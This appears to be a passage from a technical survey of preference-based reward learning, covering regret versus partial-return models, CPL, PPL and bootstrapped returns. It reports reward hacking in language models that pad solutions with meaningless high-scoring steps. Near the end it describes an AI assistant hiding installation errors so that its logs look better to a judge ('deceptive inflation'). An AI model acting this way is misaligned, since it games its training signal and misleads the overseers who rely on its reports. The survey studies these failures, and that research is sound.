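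Studies in which people give rewards directly, rather than comparing clips, have similar findings. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* reports that untrained people teaching a simulated robot used the reward signal to guide its future actions as well as to judge its past ones. Their feedback also tended to be positive. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), people trained a virtual animal, responding to isolated actions in one experiment and teaching a learner over time in the other. In both, their feedback was better explained as a comment on whether an action was right than as a reward for the animal to maximise.

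A learner that treats such comments as reward can collect reward by repeating a loop. If a teacher gives +1 for a step along the right path and −0.5 for a step back, the learner gains 0.5 each time it goes back and forth. Describing this work, Marklund and colleagues say that the misreading can lead an agent to remain in states with no true reward. But a comment on an action is closer to an advantage than to the value of a state, so these experiments do not directly test the theorem about conflation.

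### Adding up scores for promising steps

Some of the closest experiments use language models that solve mathematics problems step by step. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model using a reward for a correct final answer plus a score for each step. The step scores came from a second network, which had learned from labels generated automatically by sampling ways to continue a solution. Such a score is close to a value because it depends on how likely the solution is to reach the correct answer.

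Training with the step scores gave worse results than training with the final reward alone. The model learned to write many short steps that did not help solve the problem. In one answer, a step containing only an instruction to understand the pattern scored 0.98, and a step containing only the word "nothing" scored 0.13. The step scores for that answer totaled more than 146. Repeating an intermediate step in correct solutions also raised their total scores.

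This resembles the three-state example, since a final answer ends the episode while the model can keep adding promising steps. The experiment shows that adding up scores for promising steps can make a model worse at its task, even when it still receives the correct reward for finishing. It is not a full test of the theorem, because no person compared clips and the scoring network also failed to recognise meaningless steps.

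Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, found a similar failure with step scores learned from human labels of correctness. Their model learned to write preliminary thoughts, which scored well, and to leave out the solution, where it risked making errors. Training stopped collapsing at the start when they replaced the sum of future scores with the lowest future score, so that extra good steps could no longer make up for a bad one. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise describes assigning credit by summing rewards as a source of structural bias.

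Gao and colleagues tried two fixes that still summed rewards over steps. One subtracted a threshold from each score and capped the result at zero, so extra steps could not raise the total. The other used the difference between the scores of adjacent steps. Most terms in the sum then cancel, as they do when a reward contains the change in value, and the total stays bounded however many steps the model writes. Both fixes made training more stable in models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters.

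## Why does the additive model often work anyway?

Christiano and colleagues trained capable agents from human labels even though their model of judgement fits people poorly. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024) propose an explanation in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*. If people choose by regret, a learner that assumes partial returns recovers the optimal advantage of each action instead of the reward. An agent that treats exact advantages as rewards still learns the best behaviour.

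Successes with simulated teachers that add up rewards need no such explanation, because these teachers make the additive model correct.

### The same formula with another meaning

The additive model sums the reward at each step and the regret model sums the optimal advantage $A^*$, but their logistic formulas are otherwise the same. Their training loss is also the same, so a network that fits the choices of a judge who goes by regret approaches $A^*$, even if its designer calls the output a reward. On the three-by-three grid, it would learn the advantages of 0, −1 and −2 instead of the true reward of −1 for every move.

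### Why the exact advantage is a safe reward

Knox and colleagues prove a general result about rewards whose maximum in every state is zero:

1. No step has a positive reward, so no policy can have a return above 0.
2. Every state offers at least one action with a reward of 0, so an agent that always picks such actions has a return of exactly 0.
3. The best possible value is therefore 0 in every state, and the $Q$-value of an action under the best policy is just its immediate reward.
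4. The best policies are those that use only the zero-reward actions.

The optimal advantage meets this condition because the best action in any state has an advantage of 0. When it is used as a reward, the actions that earn 0 are also the best actions under the true reward, so both rewards have the same optimal policies. The discount factor doesn't change which policies are optimal under this reward, because an agent that acts optimally always gets a total future reward of 0. This removes one ambiguity in learning from short clips, which cannot show how much the judge discounts future reward.

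The result also follows from potential-based shaping, because the advantage is the true reward shaped by the best policy's value function. Ng and colleagues had already singled out this potential as especially helpful to a learning agent. With this shaping, the immediate reward contains everything the agent needs to choose well.

Using value itself as the reward has no such guarantee. In the three-state task of Marklund and colleagues, it made the agent stay in the intermediate state. If the reward is instead the advantage of each action, the agent receives about −1.2 per step for staying there and 0 for moving on. The advantage compares each action with the best one available in the same state, so being in a promising state adds no reward by itself.

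The guarantee therefore depends on how fully a judge accounts for the starting position. People in the delivery study did so only partly, so real judges may fall somewhere between the harmless case and the harmful one. With the weights fitted in that study, a clip of an agent waiting in a state of value $V$ gets a credit of $0.94V - 0.53V = 0.41V$, whereas the regret model gives it none. An additive model has to spread this credit over the clip's steps, and an agent could then collect it for as long as it waits.

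### Errors and loops

A network trained on a finite number of labels only estimates the advantage. Knox and colleagues show that if the highest estimate in every state is still 0, an agent trained on the estimates behaves the same as one that always picks the action with the highest estimate. If the highest estimate is not 0 in some state, the two can behave differently, usually because of a loop, a stretch of behaviour that ends in the state where it began.

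In a deterministic task without discounting, the exact advantages around a loop add up to the loop's true reward, because the changes in value cancel. On the grid, stepping away from the goal and back has a true reward of −2 and advantages of −2 and 0. Exact advantages therefore never overstate a loop's reward. But if the network's scores are too high by 1.5 at every step, each loop earns 1, and an agent that keeps going back and forth eventually earns more than the 6 it can get by walking to the goal.

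The error has to exceed the true penalty for going round the loop. On this grid, that takes an average error of more than 1 per step, but if the penalty were only 0.01 per move, an error slightly above 0.01 would be enough. The size of the error may also be a matter of chance, since adding a constant to every score does not affect comparisons of equal-length clips.

A constant that is too low causes the opposite failure. If every loop reduces the total reward, the agent ends the episode as soon as doing so yields more reward than continuing, even in a task where it should keep going.

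In the preprint of the same paper, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) tested how well the sign of the best loop predicts these failures. They used 90 grids of at most ten cells, some where the best policy ended the episode and others where it went on forever. A simulated teacher that judged by regret supplied 10, 100 or 1,000 comparisons of one-step or two-step segments, with or without random error. In each of the 1,080 runs, the researchers compared an agent trained on the estimated advantages with one that picked the action with the highest estimate.

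The two performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, the sign of the best loop correctly predicted which would do better. In the other two, both were close to optimal. A positive loop hurt the trained agent when it should have finished, and a negative one hurt it when it should have carried on. (A summary table in the paper swaps the names of the two methods, but the explanation in its text only works in this direction.)

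### Pinning the best actions to zero

Knox and colleagues studied the remedy of including segments with zero-reward steps after the task has ended. These segments also determine the level of the rewards when people compare partial returns.

Suppose one clip shows three good moves in the middle of an episode, and another shows two good moves to the goal followed by one step in the finished state. Both have a regret of 0, so the judge is indifferent. If the network scores every good move 0.5 and the step in the finished state 0, the totals are 1.5 and 1.0, and the network predicts that the judge prefers the first clip with probability 0.62. Training corrects this by pushing the score of a good move towards 0.

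In tests on 30 random grid tasks with three-step segments, agents trained on the estimated advantages did badly without the extra steps. Including them brought the highest score in each state closer to 0 and greatly improved performance. These highest scores also moved closer to 0 as the number of comparisons grew, but never reached it in every state.

A more direct remedy is to subtract the highest score in each state from all the scores in that state, which makes the maximum 0. On the 90 small grids, this removed every difference between the two ways of using the estimates. Knox and colleagues advise against it, however, because if people were comparing partial returns, the subtraction would alter a correct reward and could change which policies are best. The finished-state steps suit both kinds of judge.

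In these experiments, the teacher always judged by regret, and the tasks were small enough for the learner to store a separate score for every state and action. Under these conditions, treating the advantage as a reward usually does little harm once the learner knows what happens after an episode ends. The preprint concluded that this "explains" the success of many algorithms, which the published version softened to "may explain". Both versions warn that an arbitrary bias towards or away from ending the episode is common even with the remedy.

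### Acting on the advantage directly

A designer who believes that people judge by regret can skip reinforcement learning. The agent takes the available action with the highest estimated advantage. Adding the same constant to every estimate does not change which is highest, so neither the unknown constant nor a positive loop affects the agent's choice.

In 100 random grid tasks, Knox and colleagues estimated advantages from 100,000 error-free comparisons and gave them as rewards to an agent using Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of actions by trial and error. The agent learned faster than it did from the true reward, as the shaping argument predicts. Simply choosing the action with the highest estimated advantage did better still, because it required no practice in the environment.

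Finding the highest-scoring action is easy on a grid with four moves, but for a robot arm with continuous joint movements, the agent would have to search an infinite set of actions at every step. An unconstrained network can also output numbers that are not the advantages of any reward function.

### Contrastive Preference Learning

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, avoid both problems by training a policy in place of an advantage function. Their method, CPL, starts from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which the agent also gets a bonus for varying its actions. It maximises the expected sum of

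$$\gamma^t\big[r(s_t,a_t) - \alpha \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\big],$$

where the temperature $\alpha$ is a positive number that sets the size of the bonus. The best policy in this setting does not always take the best action. It takes better actions more often, according to a known formula:

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = e^{A^*(s,a)/\alpha}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s).$$

If $\alpha$ is 1 and the best policy chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, their advantages are log 0.8 and log 0.2, or about −0.22 and −1.61. Even the better action has an advantage below 0, because the value here includes the bonus for variety. With this bonus, $e^{A^*/\alpha}$ must sum to 1 over all actions in each state, whereas without it the largest advantage would be 0.

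The rest of the method is substitution. The regret model predicts choices from sums of advantages, and each advantage equals $\alpha$ times the logarithm of a probability. Replacing one with the other gives a loss that contains only the policy:

$$\mathrm{loss}(\pi) = -\log\,\mathrm{logistic}\Big(\alpha\sum_{t}\gamma^t\log\pi(a^+_t \mid s^+_t) - \alpha\sum_{t}\gamma^t\log\pi(a^-_t \mid s^-_t)\Big),$$

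averaged over the comparisons, where + marks the preferred segment and − the other.

Suppose that $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are both 1. The policy gives the two actions in the preferred segment probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and the two in the rejected segment 0.5 and 0.1. The products of these probabilities are 0.2 and 0.05, so the model gives the actual choice a probability of 0.2/(0.2 + 0.05) = 0.8, and the loss is 0.22. Training reduces the loss by making the actions in preferred segments more likely relative to those in rejected ones. It requires no reward network, value network or interaction with the environment.

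Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL recovers the best policy when given unlimited comparisons from a judge who follows the regret model with logistic errors. The undetermined constant disappears because a policy's probabilities must add up to 1. With $\alpha$ equal to 1, for example, adding 1 to every advantage would multiply every probability by about 2.7, so they would no longer add up to 1. The learned policy always corresponds to the optimal advantage of some reward function, although with few labels that reward function may be wrong.

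With limited data, policies that behave very differently can still have the same loss. Suppose a state has three actions, and the judge has compared only the first two, choosing each equally often. Policies with probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) then have the same loss, but the second mostly takes an action that nobody has judged. Hejna and colleagues therefore multiply the rejected segment's sum by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the loss is 0.88 for the first policy and 1.43 for the second, so training favours actions that appear in the data.

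### How well CPL performs

Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six simulated robot-arm tasks, such as opening a drawer and pressing a button. They recorded policies that succeeded about half the time, cut the recordings into 64-step segments, and labelled pairs by regret using an expert policy that always succeeded. They mainly compared CPL with P-IQL, which fits a reward with the additive model and then runs an offline reinforcement learning algorithm. Because the labels followed regret, P-IQL was treating an estimated advantage as a reward.

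CPL outperformed the other methods on five of the six tasks when the policies received the positions of the arm and objects as input and the labels were sparse (one comparison for every two segments). Its lead was larger with fewer segments but dense labels (a comparison for every possible pair). When the policies received images, CPL beat P-IQL on four tasks with dense labels, and the two were about equal with sparse labels. CPL took 10.2 hours to train from images, compared with 16.5 for P-IQL, and used less than a quarter as many parameters.

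These labels came from a teacher that matched CPL's assumptions. A smaller test used 100 or 500 human preferences about two simulated robots, one that walks and one that hops. Because there were so few labels, the researchers first trained a separate model on whole segments to predict the person's choices, then used it to label many more pairs for CPL. Higher scores are better.

| Robot and recordings | Human labels | P-IQL | CPL |
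|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, partly expert | 100 | 99.9 | 109.2 |
| Walker, early training | 500 | 71.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopper, partly expert | 100 | 88.6 | 109.1 |
| Hopper, early training | 500 | 60.2 | 72.4 |

CPL did better in three of the four comparisons and clearly worse in the other. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the labels in that comparison did not follow regret, because one person produced them using a rule planned in advance, but this explanation was not tested. The extra labelling step also makes it hard to tell how much of the gain came from the regret model.

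CPL has to assume the judge's discount factor, which is hard to find out in practice. It also needs a lot of memory for long segments.

### Taking account of who produced the segment

The optimal advantage of an action assumes that the agent behaves perfectly afterwards. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (Cho, Ju and colleagues, 2025) argues that this assumption can mislead CPL when the recordings come from agents of different ability.

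Suppose a robot can pick up a cup or leave it. A careful robot that picks it up earns a reward of 20, while a clumsy one drops it and earns 5. Leaving the cup earns either robot 10. A judge who expects each robot to act as usual prefers picking up the cup in clips of the careful robot and leaving it in clips of the clumsy one. A learner that doesn't know which robot it is watching sees contradictory labels. It may conclude that picking up the cup has a random outcome, although the difference comes from what the robots do next.

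The method of Cho and colleagues, PPL, attaches to each segment a record of the policy $\pi$ that produced it. It scores a step by $Q^\pi(s,a) - V^*(s)$, where CPL uses $Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$. In the example, the clumsy robot's decision to pick up the cup now scores 5 − 20 = −15, and the careful robot's scores 0. The researchers prove that, in the maximum-entropy setting, this score equals

$$\alpha\big[\log \pi^*(a \mid s) - \bar D(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*; s,a)\big].$$

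The first term is CPL's score. The second, $\bar D$, is the discounted sum of how far the recorded policy's choices differ from the best policy's in the states it visits later. The learner can therefore attribute a poor result to later mistakes without making the first action less likely. In practice, PPL estimates $\bar D$ from the remaining steps of the segment, and with a lookahead of zero steps, PPL reduces to CPL.

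Cho and colleagues used the same six robot-arm tasks, with recordings from either policies of similar ability or a mix of policies that succeeded 20% and 50% of the time. The table averages their success rates over the six tasks. Imitation means copying the preferred segments.

| Recordings | Pairs labelled | Imitation | P-IQL | CPL | PPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar ability | All | 58% | 63% | 51% | 68% |
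| Similar ability | Few | 55% | 69% | 51% | 72% |
| Mixed ability | All | 43% | 52% | 34% | 57% |
| Mixed ability | Few | 44% | 58% | 40% | 66% |

PPL had the highest average in every row, but much of its lead over P-IQL came from three tasks. It won 14 of the 24 individual comparisons and lost on the door-opening task with all four datasets. It used about 6% as many parameters.

CPL's results in Cho and colleagues' experiments are harder to reconcile with those of Hejna and colleagues. CPL beat P-IQL in only one of the 24 comparisons and did worse on average than plain imitation. Cho and colleagues say their labels may be noisier because they left out a step that Hejna and colleagues used to improve the expert's value estimates. If that is the reason, fitting an additive model and then running reinforcement learning may be less sensitive to noisy labels than CPL is.

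PPL also depends on knowing which policy produced each segment. When the researchers guessed the policy from the recorded actions instead of using its label, performance fell slightly for recordings of similar ability and substantially for recordings of mixed ability. A simulated expert again supplied the preferences, so the experiments do not show whether people consider an agent's future mistakes when they watch a short clip.

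Later work has extended both methods. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on a version of CPL that compares the learned policy with a reference policy. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) adapts PPL's form of regret to text.

### When the environment changes

Advantages learned under the old dynamics can mislead an agent after the dynamics change, as the grid example with new walls showed. The problem is worse for CPL and PPL because they produce only a policy, with no separate reward for training a new one.

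Working backwards from the policy to a reward does not solve this. Cho and colleagues show that, in the maximum-entropy setting, the rewards that make a policy $\pi^*$ optimal are exactly those of the form

$$r(s,a) = \alpha\log\pi^*(a \mid s) + \beta(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s' \mid s,a)\,\beta(s'),$$

where $\beta$ can be any function of the state. Suppose a policy usually takes the left door, which leads to a warm room, over the right door, which leads to a cold one. With $\beta$ equal to 0 everywhere, the formula gives a reward for choosing the left door. With a suitably higher $\beta$ for the warm room, the doors are equally good in themselves and the reward comes from being warm. Both rewards explain the policy equally well. If a builder swaps the rooms, the first still favours the left door and the second favours the right.

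Knox and colleagues mention better generalisation to new dynamics as a reason to learn a reward even when people judge by regret, but they did not test whether it generalises better. The method used in the delivery study learns a reward from such judgements, but Hejna and colleagues consider algorithms of this kind brittle and note that researchers had tried them only on simple grids.

The judge's choices also reflect the dynamics the judge believes in, which may not be the real ones. Assmus and colleagues object that the regret model requires people to understand all of an environment's transitions well enough to estimate advantages. If a judge wrongly believes that a door is locked, walking towards it will look like a mistake to them, and a learner that fits their choices will give that step a low score even if the additive formula works well.

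## Can the reward be recovered when the judge is wrong about the environment?

Marklund and Van Roy describe a person who wants a robot to reach a treasure in a grid as quickly as possible. Clip A shows the robot taking one step to the left, away from the treasure, and clip B shows it taking two steps towards it. Each step has a reward of −1, so the partial returns are −1 and −2. Someone who knows that the left edge is a dead end will probably prefer clip B. But someone who believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, will prefer clip A. The two people have the same goal and disagree only about the dynamics.

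For example, in a row of seven cells, the robot starts in cell 2. The treasure in cell 7 is worth 10 and ends the episode, and each move subtracts 1. Clip A ends in cell 1 and clip B in cell 4. Both people think cell 4 is three moves from the treasure, which gives it a value of 7. Cell 1 is really six moves away and has a value of 4, but the person who believes in wraparound thinks it is one move away and has a value of 9.

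Marklund and Van Roy assume that each person compares *bootstrapped returns*. For a segment that ends in state $s_n$, this is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_n),$$

where $V$ is the judge's own estimate of future reward, whether or not it is accurate. The usual logistic formula then gives these choices:

| What the judge believes | Clip A | Clip B | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
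| The left edge is a wall | −1 + 4 = 3 | −2 + 7 = 5 | 0.12 |
| The grid wraps around | −1 + 9 = 8 | −2 + 7 = 5 | 0.95 |

If a learner fits the additive model to labels from the judge who believes in wraparound, it has to put the expected treasure into the step scores. With one-step clips, it gives a move into cell 1 the same score as a move into cell 6, which is right beside the treasure. The robot can then collect that score repeatedly by pushing against the left wall. Marklund and colleagues showed that learning value as reward causes this kind of harm even when the judge's beliefs are correct.

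With the regret model, the learner correctly treats the left edge as a wall and assumes the judge does too. The only remaining reason to go left is that something good is there, so the learner infers a large reward at the left end.

A learner that uses the bootstrapped return can attribute the same choice to a high value for cell 1 and leave the reward at −1 per move. It then discards the value function and trains the robot on the reward alone, and the robot learns during training that the left edge is a dead end.

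Clips of different lengths can show whether the judge likes cell 1 for its own sake or for what comes next, because reward counts at every step and value only once. One comparison is not enough. To this judge, a clip of the robot pushing against the wall for one move is worth −1 + 9 = 8, and a clip of it pushing for three moves is worth −3 + 9 = 6. A judge who enjoyed seeing the robot in cell 1 would prefer the longer clip.

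### Fitting a reward and a value together

The learning algorithm needs only a small change to the additive model. It fits two functions, $\hat r$ and $\hat V$, which can be tables or neural networks, and predicts

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \mathrm{logistic}\Big(\sum_t \hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t) + \hat V(s^1_{\mathrm{end}}) - \sum_t \hat r(s^2_t,a^2_t) - \hat V(s^2_{\mathrm{end}})\Big).$$

Gradient descent adjusts both functions to reduce the same cross-entropy loss as before. The learner doesn't need access to the judge's beliefs or the real dynamics. Unlike a regret learner, it also doesn't have to solve the task again whenever the reward estimate changes.

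In a task that ends, the designer should also set the value of the finished state to zero. Otherwise the learner could assign the treasure's 10 to the value of cell 7 and give the final move a reward of −1, because every clip that ends with that move has the same total either way.

### The Alignment Theorem

Marklund and Van Roy justify this model with two axioms about a judge's preferences. The first concerns lotteries (probability distributions) over endless futures.

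1. Some reward function expresses the judge's preferences between lotteries, so that the judge prefers the lottery with more expected total reward.
2. The judge has some policy and some transition probabilities in mind, and prefers one segment to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it.

The policy and transition probabilities that the judge imagines can be wrong, but the judge must believe that the long-run share of time the agent spends in each state does not depend on the segment. This excludes a judge who thinks one segment leaves the robot in a pit forever and the other leaves it at the goal forever.

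By the Alignment Theorem, these axioms imply that some pair of functions $(r, V)$ reproduces all the judge's preferences between segments through bootstrapped returns, and that in any such pair, $r$ expresses the judge's preferences between lotteries. The learner therefore recovers these preferences between lotteries without knowing what the judge believes about the environment.

The proof has three main steps:

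1. Take a reward that expresses the judge's preferences and subtract the average reward per step that the judge expects in the long run. The sum of what remains is finite, even over an endless future.
2. Split that sum at the end of the segment. The first part is the adjusted reward inside the segment, and the second is a value that depends only on the last state. This gives one pair $(r, V)$ that fits.
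3. Show that any other pair that fits has the same reward, apart from a positive scale factor and a constant.

The third step of the argument compares segments that end in the same state, so that the value of that state cancels. Suppose two candidate rewards both assign 1 to the best step and 0 to the worst, but one assigns 0.6 to an intermediate step and the other assigns it 0.4. Compare a segment that repeats the intermediate step ten times with one that contains the best step five times and the worst step five times. The first segment totals 6 under the first candidate and 4 under the second, while the other segment totals 5 under both. The candidates predict opposite choices, so they cannot both fit the judge's preferences.

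The judge's beliefs affect the adjusted reward only through the average subtracted in the first step, and this average is the same for every state and action. Subtracting a constant does not change which policy is optimal in the endless tasks that the theorem covers.

The theorem's proof assumes the judge can compare sequences of any length, including ones the environment could never produce. If the judge's errors are logistic, however, short segments can be enough.

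### Two judges with the same goal

Marklund and Van Roy tested the algorithm on a five-by-five grid with two simulated judges. Both wanted the robot to reach the top right corner and stay there. Each step in that corner earned a reward of 1, and each step elsewhere earned 0. Both imagined a robot that moved closer to the goal with probability 0.9 at each step and otherwise stayed put. The first judge knew that the walls were solid. The second thought the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side, so it placed a high value on every corner.

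Each judge compared clips of length 3 in which the robot moved at random. The researchers made the problem harder by removing pairs of clips that ended in the same state. They rescaled each learned reward to run from 0 to 1 and measured its root mean squared error. With roughly 15,000 comparisons the error fell to 0.1, and the labels from both judges led to the same reward.

That is a lot of labels for estimating 50 numbers. The reward depended only on the state, so the learner had to estimate one reward and one value for each of the 25 cells. The experiment also measured only the error in the reward and did not train a robot on it.

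Multiplying the first judge's values by 2, 4 or 8 made learning much slower. The shape of the logistic curve may explain this. Suppose the value of the last state favours one clip by 8, and the learner has to determine whether the rewards inside the clips favour that same clip by 1 or the other clip by 1. The judge will choose the other clip about once in 8,100 comparisons in the first case and once in 1,100 in the second, so the learner needs thousands of comparisons to tell the cases apart.

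If both clips end in the same state, the values cancel. The judge then chooses the first clip 73% of the time in one case and 27% in the other, so a few dozen answers are enough to tell the two cases apart. Using only such pairs sped up learning, especially when the values were large.

If whole trajectories also share their first state and transitions are deterministic, partial return and regret agree too, as *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* notes. Pairs that end in the same state are easy to find on a small grid, but two recordings of a robot arm rarely end in exactly the same position.

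### When the judge chooses in another way

The bootstrapped return is itself an assumption about how the judge forms preferences. Marklund and Van Roy analyzed the case where the judge and the learner use different models. The table shows whether a learner with unlimited data and knowledge of the real transition probabilities is guaranteed to recover a reward that matches the judge's preferences.

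| How the judge chooses | Additive learner | Regret learner | Bootstrapped learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| By partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| By regret, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| By regret, with false beliefs | No | No | No |
| By bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

The bootstrapped learner succeeds in the first row because it can set every value to zero, which turns its model into the additive one. The judge in that row breaks the second axiom, so Marklund and Van Roy add a fictitious state in which nothing more happens and let the judge imagine that every clip leads there.

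The regret learner can fail in the first row because it treats a step preferred for its immediate reward as the better decision. Suppose an agent in a good state can stay, for a reward of −0.1, or move to a bad state, for a reward of 0. Every step from the bad state has a reward of −1. A judge who goes by partial return prefers the clip of the agent moving. The regret learner infers that moving is the best action, so its agent leaves the good state whenever it gets there.

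In the second row, the additive and bootstrapped learners both recover each action's advantage, which is a safe reward in the training environment. Marklund and Van Roy extend Knox and colleagues' earlier result by showing that this holds for advantages measured against any fixed policy, not just the best one.

In the last row, the additive learner's mistakes depend on which pairs the designer shows. Suppose one action has a reward of 0 and another 0.5, but clips of the first usually end in a state worth 1 and clips of the second in a state worth −1. The totals are then 1 and −0.5, so the judge prefers the first action 82% of the time, although its reward is lower. If such pairs are common enough, the additive learner will rank the first action higher, even if the judge's values are accurate.

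All three learners can fail in the third row. A judge who goes by regret scores each decision by where they *believe* it leads, whatever the clip shows. In the row of seven cells, a judge who believes in wraparound thinks moving left from cell 1 leads straight to the treasure. They give this move an advantage of 0, even if they see the robot hit the wall, and give moving right an advantage of −2.

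The additive learner uses these advantages as rewards. So does the bootstrapped learner, because it can fit every label with all values set to zero. A robot trained on these rewards can push against the wall forever for a total reward of 0, while walking from cell 1 to the treasure gives a total of −5. The regret learner searches for a reward that makes the same actions best in the real grid, so its robot pushes against the wall too.

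The method's success therefore depends on whether mistaken judges evaluate a clip by where it ends or by whether each decision seemed right. Marklund and Van Roy did not test human judges. The delivery study is only partly relevant, because its participants knew the rules. Their judgments gave the start value about half the weight it has in regret, and it has no weight in the bootstrapped return, so they fell about halfway between the two.

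Marklund and Van Roy suggest adding another learned function, this time of the segment's first state, which would also cover the deterministic form of regret. But if transitions are deterministic, the extra function would let the learner add potential-based shaping to the reward and cancel its effect on every prediction by adjusting the functions for the first and last states. The labels would then determine the reward only up to shaping, and state-action scores that include shaping can mislead an agent when the dynamics change.

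### Do false beliefs affect people's labels?

A randomised trial with 211 people supports the idea that people's feedback depends on what they believe about the environment. In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) taught participants how movement worked in a grid world, then used written instructions to change those beliefs. The participants' feedback changed with their beliefs when they chose between pairs, corrected a robot's path and decided whether to switch the robot off.

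The trial shows that a learner can mistake a judge's false belief about the environment for a preference. It doesn't establish whether people with false beliefs choose by regret or by bootstrapped return. People may revise their beliefs as they watch, since a clip of a robot hitting a wall is evidence that the grid does not wrap around. Marklund and Van Roy assume that beliefs stay fixed and leave the case of a judge who learns from the clips to future work.

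### Learning the judge's beliefs as well

If judges do score decisions by what they believe, a learner can try to estimate those beliefs along with the reward. *What Is It You Really Want of Me?* (Gong and Zhang, 2020) does this with ratings of single recordings. In its example, a robot vacuum cleaner gets stuck on hardwood floors. An owner who doesn't know this may give it a low rating for avoiding the living room, even though that was the right decision.

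Their method, GeReL, assumes that the judge works out the best policy under their own beliefs and then rates how well the robot's actions match it. The predicted rating is the highest possible rating times the geometric mean of the probabilities that this policy gives to the robot's actions. For example, if the policy gives two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the geometric mean is 0.6, and the predicted rating is 3 when the highest is 5. GeReL searches for the rewards, and the transition probabilities the judge believes in, that best explain the ratings.

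Gong and Zhang tested it on a seven-by-seven grid with simulated judges who had mixed up the robot's controls. For judges who thought up and down were reversed, the learned reward was 12.2 away from the true one. When the same method assumed that the judge's beliefs were correct, the distance was 26.7, and it learned roughly the opposite of what the judge wanted.

The paper also reports a small study in which people rated a robot that fetched coffee. In the rain, the robot could hold an umbrella to stay dry, at the risk of spilling the coffee. One group saw a humanoid robot and the other a mobile robot, with 12 valid responses in each group. The humanoid was less likely to spill, but people thought it was more likely to (3.6 against 2.9 on a five-point scale). They also cared more about it getting wet (3.7 against 2.8). GeReL recovered this difference in preferences, while the version that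 assumed people's beliefs were correct found the opposite.

Gong and Zhang acknowledge that the recovered reward is not unique, because many combinations of reward and belief can explain the same ratings. A judge who rates moves to the left highly may believe that the grid wraps around, or may want the robot on the left. The recovered reward therefore depends partly on the method's assumptions. Bootstrapped returns avoid much of this ambiguity because the judge responds to outcomes in the clip.

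Another way to reduce the ambiguity is to learn a person's beliefs from tasks whose goal is already known. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018), Reddy, Dragan and Levine estimated how users thought a system responded to their actions, then used the estimate to interpret the users' demonstrations of other behaviour. In simulations, this method learned accurate rewards from misguided demonstrations, which a standard method could not do.

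Recovering the reward may not require a perfect estimate of the person's beliefs about the environment. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) reports simulations in which demonstrators underestimated how often their moves would go wrong. The error in the learned reward depended less on the size of this mistake than on how much it changed their behaviour.

### Judges who see only part of what happened

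The methods so far assume that the judge and the learner both see every state that matters to the reward. But a judge may know exactly how the environment works and still not see what the agent did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a judge who sees only some observations, forms a belief about what happened, and chooses the recording with the higher expected return under that belief. If the learner assumes that the judge saw everything, it learns to score behaviour by how good it looks to the judge.

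In one published example, an AI assistant installs software and can hide error messages. A log with no mention of the software may mean that the assistant skipped the installation, or that the installation failed and the assistant hid the error. Suppose skipping is worth 0, a visible failure −5 and a hidden failure −6. If the judge thinks there is a 10% chance that such a log hides a failure, the judge values it at −0.6. The judge therefore rates hiding the error 4.4 higher than showing it, although hiding it is really 1 worse.

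A different problem can arise if the judge assumes that a silent log means the assistant skipped its work. The assistant may then produce long logs that the judge would rather not read. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification* and the earlier failure *deceptive inflation*. They prove that, when each state always produces the same observation, at least one of the two occurs whenever this kind of learning replaces an optimal policy with one that only looks optimal.

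Knowing the judge's beliefs helps a learner recover the reward, but it is not always enough. A successful installation looks the same to the judge whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors. The learner can therefore infer from the labels only the average reward of the two cases, weighted by how likely the judge thinks each one is. In simulations, a learner that knew the judge's beliefs found the best policy in three of four cases where the standard method had failed. In one of those three, the theory predicted that the labels would leave the reward ambiguous, and Lang and colleagues attributed the success to luck.

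They also prove that if the labels leave no such ambiguity, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred returns. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) relaxes the requirement in another way, by letting the learner use a more flexible model of belief, as long as it includes the judge's actual belief model as a special case and leaves no ambiguity of its own. The paper suggests building such models from large pretrained networks, but this remains a proposal.

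### When the learner's model is inexact

Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study a learner that cannot see the state and estimates it from noisy observations using a learned model of the dynamics. They assume that the labels follow summed rewards calculated with the correct probabilities for the hidden states, so the mistakes are the learner's and not the judge's.

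The bound on the error in the learned reward has three parts. The first comes from the limited number of comparisons and shrinks as one over the square root of that number. The second comes from the learner's mistaken estimates of the hidden states, and the third from a term that keeps the calculation stable. More comparisons do not directly reduce the last two. With the recommended settings, both grow roughly with the square root of the error in the state estimates, so halving them requires cutting that error to about a quarter.

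In synthetic experiments with up to 50,000 comparisons, more labels reduced the error in the reward, while worse state estimates generally increased it. These experiments added errors to the state estimates directly, without running a learned model.

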